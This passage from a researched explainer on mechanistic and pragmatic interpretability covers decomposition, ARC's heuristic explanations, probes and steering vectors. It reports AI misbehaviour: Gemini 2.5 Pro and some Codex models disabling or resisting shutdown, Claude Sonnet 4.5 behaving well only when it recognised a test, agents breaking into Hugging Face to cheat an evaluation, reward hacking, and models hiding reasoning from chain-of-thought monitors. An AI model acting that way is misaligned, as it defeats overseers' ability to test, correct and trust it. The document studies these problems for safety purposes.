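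The requirement covers every combination of unimportant pieces, including partial removals. In the earlier example, removing A and B together leaves a total of 2 and preserves the answer, so both might count as unimportant under a simpler test. But removing A alone gives −1, so under the stricter test A and B are both important and the explanation has to include them.

Nobody can try every combination, since 100 pieces that can each be fully kept or fully removed already allow about 10^30 combinations. During training, the team uses random combinations and an adversarial search, which looks step by step for the combination that does the most damage.

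They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the weights that turn tokens into activations and back. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and processing an average token required 205 of them. Keeping only the important pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the original had reached 12% of the way through its training. OpenAI's researchers reported that replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE's reconstruction raised its loss to the level it had reached 10% of the way through training, though the two models differ too much for a close comparison.

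The adversarial search gives a much less favourable result. After 20 steps, the tokens the original model would produce were typically 2.3 times less likely. After 80 steps they were about 46 times less likely, and after 160 steps, tens of billions of times less likely. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces destroys the model's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such searches isn't necessarily desirable, but they describe the decomposition as clearly not robust at 160 steps.

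The team could still use the pieces to trace how the model closes brackets and chooses between "his" and "her". They also rewrote by hand the part of its computation that predicts emotions, and the edit had predictable effects. These are good examples of partial insight into a model about 500 times smaller than the Qwen model whose neurons Goodfire described.

### Rewriting a network as code

Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to turn networks into ordinary programs, which people can inspect and sometimes prove things about. In 2024, Eric Michaud, Isaac Liao, Tegmark and colleagues presented a system called MIPS. It starts from a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a short list of numbers called its hidden state. MIPS simplifies the network and tries to represent its hidden states as whole numbers or bits.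 It then searches for short formulas that reproduce each update and writes them in Python.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs directly from examples, solved 30, but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. That comparison is now dated, but MIPS still works only when a network has learned something close to a short program, such as adding two binary numbers. Much of what a language model has learned is facts, like the capital of Texas, and loose associations, and there may be no short program that captures them.

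A program that does a task correctly may still not explain the network. If the network gets 95% of cases right and the program gets 100%, the program doesn't show when or why the network fails, which is what a safety researcher most wants to know.

### The argument that full understanding is unattainable

A commenter under Gao's essay argued that no version of full understanding is both ambitious and attainable. No person could hold in mind everything a frontier model has learned. Researchers could instead aim to answer any question about the model on demand, but to be certain of even one answer, they would have to know the whole model well enough to show that "there's no hidden structure anywhere" that invalidates that answer. For example, finding a circuit for writing secure code would not prove that a model always writes secure code, because an unexamined part might override the circuit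 when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

Researchers might settle for strong but imperfect arguments. The commenter used to be more optimistic about these, but now thinks self-repair and negative heads make them hard in practice. The commenter also asks how ambitious researchers' work would differ from pragmatic interpretability if they did settle for such arguments. The commenter still likes most of the ambitious research programmes and thinks many of them are more likely to carry over to very different future systems.

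In the same discussion, a mathematician raised the related worry that every small region of possible inputs might have a valid explanation, but no single explanation covers them all. Attribution graphs would never reveal this because they explain one prompt at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues hope pieces that hold up when removed in any combination will together explain the whole range of inputs, so the failures after 80 or 160 steps are directly relevant to this worry.

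Gao argues that full understanding would bring large benefits and that researchers can measure whether they are getting closer to it. He doesn't show that it is possible, and he writes that it might not be. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. Understanding why a safety method works should also help researchers predict when it will stop working.

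He proposes the simulation test that Goodfire later applied to neurons as a measurement for features, and causal scrubbing for circuits. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the swap should make no difference.

Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest metrics Gao's team can devise, so there was no measurable progress to report by the standard closest to full understanding. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve, and sensibly recommends moving gradually from weaker metrics to stronger ones.

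The commenter argues convincingly that we can't be certain about a frontier model. The argument is weaker against the claim that ambitious work could make our answers much more reliable than they are now. How much more reliable is an empirical question, and it is easiest to test on small models.

### Explanations that nobody has to understand

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, drops the requirement that a person understand the explanation. It wants algorithms that work out facts about a model's behaviour from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. ARC has called the results heuristic explanations, because they are careful estimates rather than proofs. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a set of test models that have 8 to 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks.

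One task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For a sequence of two, this is the smaller number. ARC built a perfect solution by hand, with two neurons, *a* and *b*, that start at zero. For each input *x*, the network computes

new *a* = max(0, *b* − *a* + *x*)
new *b* = max(0, *a* − *b* − *x*)

Given 5 and then 3, the neurons go from (0, 0) to (5, 0) to (0, 2). The first position scores *a* − *b* = −2 and the second scores *b* − *a* = 2, so the network correctly picks the second position. In general, *a* − *b* ends up equal to the second number minus the first.

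The trained model has ten parameters with the same pattern of signs, but two quantities that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000. ARC used this difference to calculate that the model should fail about once in 13,000 tries, which is close to the measured rate. Estimating such a small rate by testing the model would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also has a test for full understanding. It adds up, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation has to accept without deriving. The explanation is complete if this total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. Here the total is about 40 bits, of which 22 come from the two nearly equal quantities, and ARC is fairly comfortable saying that this model passes.

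The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters and handles sequences of three. The next one it studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, and handles sequences of ten with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number up to a certain point, and another tracks the largest with one input left out. Most of the other 11 are more densely connected. ARC used the same idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate, but could not match most of its neurons to those of the trained model.

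ARC now aims for something easier than full understanding. Running the 432-parameter model on 10,000 random sequences would give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to get an equally good estimate from the weights alone with the same amount of computation. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, ARC's Jacob Hilton (2026) still presented this as the practical intermediate target. Such estimates would be most valuable for failures too rare to turn up in any test. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

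Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC regards understanding AlgZoo's models as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. The hard part with the 432-parameter model is using knowledge of its neurons to explain its behaviour. Having more neurons does not obviously make that easier, even if a large model has room to give each job its own neuron, as Cammarata's vision networks seemed to do.

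In October 2026, Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. He was responding to Cammarata's essay. His figure and Cammarata's 90% conflict less than they seem to, because Cammarata was counting neurons whose role someone can describe, while ARC's standard requires deriving what the whole network will do. Hilton's number is a judgement, since researchers have no agreed unit for measuring how much of a model they understand.

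### Automating the work

People cannot do this work by hand at the scale of a frontier model. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues argued in *FIND* (2023) that larger models would almost certainly require tools to write and check descriptions of their parts. They built artificial functions with known workings and asked language models to experiment with inputs, then describe each function. The descriptions often captured the general behaviour but missed local details, such as a small range of inputs where a function behaved differently. A hidden trigger in a language model would be a detail of this kind.

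Goodfire's work showed that AI agents can now write descriptions of individual neurons in large models, and Bushnaq and colleagues also labelled their pieces automatically. Automated reading of whole circuits is at an earlier stage. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* automates the reading of attribution graphs, but its evidence comes from short factual prompts on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. It doesn't cover long chains of reasoning or prompts designed to mislead the model, and it doesn't explicitly model attention patterns.

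The case for optimism is mainly that AI could do the labour. Spending a minute on each of the 3.3 million poles in Qwen3-32B would take one person more than six years without a break, but 1,000 agents working at that speed would finish in under three days. Another commenter on Gao's essay listed automation among the reasons ambitious interpretability might succeed in time, and suggested judging a research programme by what it could achieve with ten years of effort and a lot of AI labour.

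Checking the explanations does not get easier in the same way. Agents can test explanations without human judgement by swapping in simulated activations, but Goodfire's neuron descriptions only partly passed this test. If agents try many explanations and keep the highest-scoring ones, they will also find some that score well because of flaws in the test, just as the search for small circuits found circuits that the model did not use. Having a second AI system review the work brings back Olah's worry about trusting one system to audit another.

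ARC's approach avoids part of the problem because its output is a number. Anyone can check a predicted error rate of one in 13,000 against a few hundred thousand runs. A predicted rate of one in a trillion is too low to check this way, so researchers would have to trust the method because it had worked on failures common enough to measure.

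## Using partial insight on safety problems: the pragmatic approach and its critics

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used to hope that researchers could understand a whole network. When he entered the field around 2021, he thought this was unlikely to succeed but worth trying. In one early project, he trained a small network to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. He studied its weights and found that it represented the numbers as waves and combined them using trigonometric identities. This raised the possibility that other networks were just as orderly.

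By September 2025 he had changed his mind. He told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, that he no longer saw a realistic way to understand enough of a model to give robust guarantees about it. He had previously seen a low chance that interpretability would be an "incredibly big deal", but now saw a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal".

Even simple answers have many small causes, and a full explanation would have to include all of them. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, a model looks up the fact. But the word "Jordan" alone probably makes "basketball" a little more likely, and so does the fact that basketball is a common sport. Nanda doubts that any method can guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and compares this to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. He wants interpretability to find deception fairly reliably, as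 one safeguard among several.

He had also become enthusiastic about probes, which need so little compute that they can run on every request. In his team's tests on harmful prompts, jailbreaks often got the model to comply, but its activations still showed that it recognised the request as harmful. A probe could therefore detect the harm even when the model didn't refuse. Nanda cautions that few people have tried to defeat such probes. Deception is also harder to probe for than harmful requests, because researchers need examples where they know the model is lying rather than mistaken.

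### Two earlier sceptics

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and left it out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety. He argues that nobody should expect to compress a huge model into an explanation short enough for a person to follow. Scientists usually study complex systems such as the weather through their large-scale patterns, and he thinks AI researchers should do the same.

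His alternative is representation engineering, which he, Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It doesn't require researchers to identify neurons or trace circuits. In a simple version, they have a model respond to the same prompts honestly and then dishonestly, and record its activations. Suppose the average activation is (4, 1) for honest responses and (1, 2) for dishonest ones. The difference, (3, −1), is a steering vector. Adding it to an activation should make the model more honest, and measuring how far an activation points along it gives a rough honesty detector.

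The method is called top-down because it starts from a concept people already have. This gives it the weakness Olah saw in probes for dog heads. If the honest responses are also more formal, the vector will partly represent formality, and researchers have to test for this separately.

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made a different complaint in a 2023 series of essays. He argued that too many interpretability papers relied on toy problems and on the researchers' own sense that an explanation looked right. He wanted researchers to judge interpretability tools as engineers would, by whether they solve practical problems better than the alternatives. He and his colleagues planted hidden triggers in image classifiers and tested whether interpretability tools could reveal them. Many standard tools often failed, even when given images that contained the trigger.

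### Google DeepMind's procedure

Nanda's team adopted much of this engineering outlook. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues credit Casper, among others, with making many of their points earlier. They begin a project by choosing a real safety goal, such as catching a future model that secretly works against its developers. Since they can't test a future model, they choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. They ask whether success on the task would convince them that they were closer to the goal. If not, they pick another task.

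Next they try the simplest methods, including changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering. They develop a more complicated method only if these fall short, and they compare it with the simple ones. Researchers may also explore without a task in mind, but the team sets a time limit, often two weeks. After that, they should be able to show that their findings help with some task, or at least correctly predict the result of a new experiment.

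The team adopted this procedure because of its work on SAEs. For much of 2024, it measured progress by how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations for a given number of active latents. Nobody could say how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful, so the team learned little from better scores. It learned far more from the practical tests in which SAE probes performed worse than linear probes.

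Nanda and colleagues do not rule out that ambitious work could succeed with more time and investment, and they want it to be one bet among many. They think networks contain some clear structure that drives most of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. Researchers have made little progress on the long tail, and the team is willing to work around it. They agree that, in a strictly technical sense, this means giving up on complete reverse engineering, but not on safety.

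### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and awareness of being tested

Their main example comes from Anthropic's 2025 testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it deliberately chose the most ethical action. More realistic tests were hard to produce cheaply, because the model could tell when another language model had written the text.

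Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a steering vector for awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations. The measured rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple steering, although researchers had developed them partly to find cleaner directions for such concepts.

Neither figure is the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in ordinary use. The steering only partly removed the awareness, so the tests may still have missed some misbehaviour. The vector might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could cause misbehaviour that the model would not otherwise show. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they consider it important to check. One check would be to subtract unrelated vectors of the same size and see whether the rate rises as much. Even with these doubts, the result is a strong reason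 not to take the 0% at face value.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the shutdown script

In the second case, the team didn't need to examine the model's internals. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems on a computer and told it that the machine would shut down before the model finished. In what looked like self-preservation, the model sometimes prevented the shutdown by disabling a script, even when explicitly asked to allow it.

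The team first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Gemini seemed confused about whether to follow the instruction to finish the problems or the conflicting instruction to allow the shutdown. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

This is a causal test of the explanation, since the team changed the suspected cause and the behaviour disappeared. But the test covered only one model in one setting. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The Google DeepMind team couldn't examine those models because their weights are not public.

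### Anthropic changes its priorities

Reading a model's chain of thought is useful only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

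This is one of Lindsey's reasons for changing what Anthropic's interpretability team works on. The team used to aim mainly to understand models fully, by splitting them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

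Demand for such work has increased because of recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its outputs may not reveal. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment. It still does some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

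The team's new priorities are, if anything, closer than its old ones to Amodei's 2027 target of reliably detecting most problems, so the team has not necessarily abandoned that target.

### Turning activations into words

In 2026, the team introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool meant to show what concepts a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, each giving the rate at which one number in a later activation changes when one number in an earlier activation changes slightly. Researchers average these slopes over many token positions to get a single matrix *J* for each layer. For an activation *x*, the product *Jx* estimates the effect that *x* usually has later in the model, and the researchers translate this into a list of words. When a model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas, a good list from a middle layer would include "Texas",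 even though the model doesn't need to write that word in its answer.

The lens misses effects that cancel out when averaged. If one number raises the score for "Texas" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, its average slope is zero. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address a related problem, that some positions give very noisy slopes that spoil the average. They sort activations into clusters, compute a separate Jacobian for each cluster and learn how much weight to give it, which mostly means discarding clusters that produce poor lists. In their preliminary tests, the new version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

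Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method uncovered cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards descriptions that help the second copy rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true, so Anthropic's researchers checked the findings with other methods.

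Partial insight can also show that a safety measure works less well than it seems. Some developers try to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained this way, using neurons chosen partly from the lens's word lists. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Nanda had made the same criticism in 2025. The difference matters because an attacker can restore hidden knowledge more easily than recreate knowledge that has been removed.

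### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire, where Cammarata and Bushnaq do some of the field's most ambitious work, has a pragmatic business. It sells a platform called Silico, with versions for language models, the life sciences, and robotics and vision. The company's broader aim, according to its *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, is to let developers choose what a model learns from each training example.

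Suppose a model trains on solutions to maths problems written in the style of a pirate. It gets better at maths, but it also learns to talk like a pirate. Goodfire splits the change that each example would make to the model into labelled parts, such as arithmetic and pirate speech, so the developer can keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate speech. Deleting the direction that represents pirate speech fails because the model learns the style another way, but Goodfire reports that other algorithms work. It says it can make useful progress without fully understanding a model, since broad traits such as verbosity and caution are already relatively easy to detect and change.

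Goodfire has also traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes, using open models and data from Ai2, a non-profit research institute. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model exploits flaws in how it is graded. The paper responds to an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation.

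That summer's security breaches also led OpenAI to contact Goodfire. OpenAI's leaders spoke to the start-up several times and considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. No sale followed, but on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will assess the company's models from within.

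Goodfire's researchers will use their platform to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. They will work mainly for an audience of OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish what they learn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the extra help but thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. Apollo Research, another of the four, will publish two reports, and OpenAI may not demand cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire's arrangement is good evidence that a leading developer finds partial insight useful, but it gives the public less of an independent check than Apollo's does.

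### Training against the detector

Amodei's warning against training a model on what a scan finds applies to probes too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, made the same point earlier, in a 2022 essay. He wrote that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

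Developers can cause the problem without training on the detector directly. Suppose every retrained version of a model is deceptive, and a probe has an independent 10% chance of missing each one. If the developers retrain until a version passes, the chance that they accept a deceptive model within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

Goodfire's partial answer was to train a model to make fewer false statements using rewards from a probe that read a frozen copy of the model. The model in training could not earn a higher reward just by changing its own activations, because the probe never read them. The method reduced false statements and kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe still worked on the trained model. A model could still learn to write falsehoods that the probe doesn't detect in the frozen copy's activations, and these experiments did not involve a model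 that was trying to deceive anyone. Goodfire also suggests using one set of techniques for training and another for testing, which would help as long as the two sets don't miss the same problems.

### Success without understanding

A method can do well on a proxy task without explaining anything. Steering Sonnet 4.5 exposed a problem with the tests without showing how the model recognises them. A lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching only models that openly write "I should lie now", but miss a model that plans its lies carefully.

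Nanda and colleagues accept the danger and tell researchers to keep looking for ways in which success on a task could fail to bring progress toward the goal. They also note that a task can test understanding directly. Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, for example, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged other teams to find it. Most teams succeeded, and one with access to an SAE did so easily that its member in New York finished before colleagues on the West Coast had started work.

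However, the task was an imperfect proxy. The teams could search the training data, where a small share of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions were essentially text searches. The experiment shows that an SAE can speed up an investigation, but if a model developed its own goal during training, the data might contain no such documents.

### Quick gains and breakthroughs

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, objected that planning research around foreseeable benefits steers people away from the most important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Ngo worries that many safety researchers have stopped aiming for a deep understanding of intelligence. He later clarified that this worry was mainly about other kinds of safety work, which he finds less principled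 than pragmatic interpretability.

The Google DeepMind team concedes that he might be right about breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs. But they think such work already attracts too many researchers because people enjoy it. Another commenter replied to Ngo that most progress comes from small steps, and that many people believe such steps can reduce the risk substantially. If small steps can't do that, Gao's case for ambitious research becomes much stronger.

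The team's own leading example partly supports Ngo. Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which steered Sonnet 4.5, tends to follow its curiosity until it understands a behaviour, and uses objective tasks mainly to confirm the result at the end. Nanda and colleagues regard the group as unusually successful and doubt that most researchers could safely copy its approach.

### Naming neurons and predicting thoughts

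Yudkowsky has a more basic objection, which applies to ambitious and pragmatic researchers alike. He thinks that naming what neurons respond to is very far from predicting what an AI will think, and that interpretability is falling behind as AI becomes more capable. He also thinks detection would not be enough, because researchers could discover that a model was planning to harm people without learning how to build one that wasn't, and a less careful developer might go ahead anyway.

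Nanda replies that imperfect checks can still help if researchers use them early. If researchers can be fairly confident that today's models aren't sabotaging their work, they can use those models to help check the next generation. He is not sure this will work, but he doesn't think it is doomed.

Lindsey reports that models now do more of their reasoning silently. This supports Yudkowsky's view, because interpretability has to improve just to keep oversight at its present level. Cammarata's descriptions of single neurons don't settle the question. Researchers could test Yudkowsky's claim more directly by using a new model's internals to predict how it will behave in untested situations, then running the model to check.
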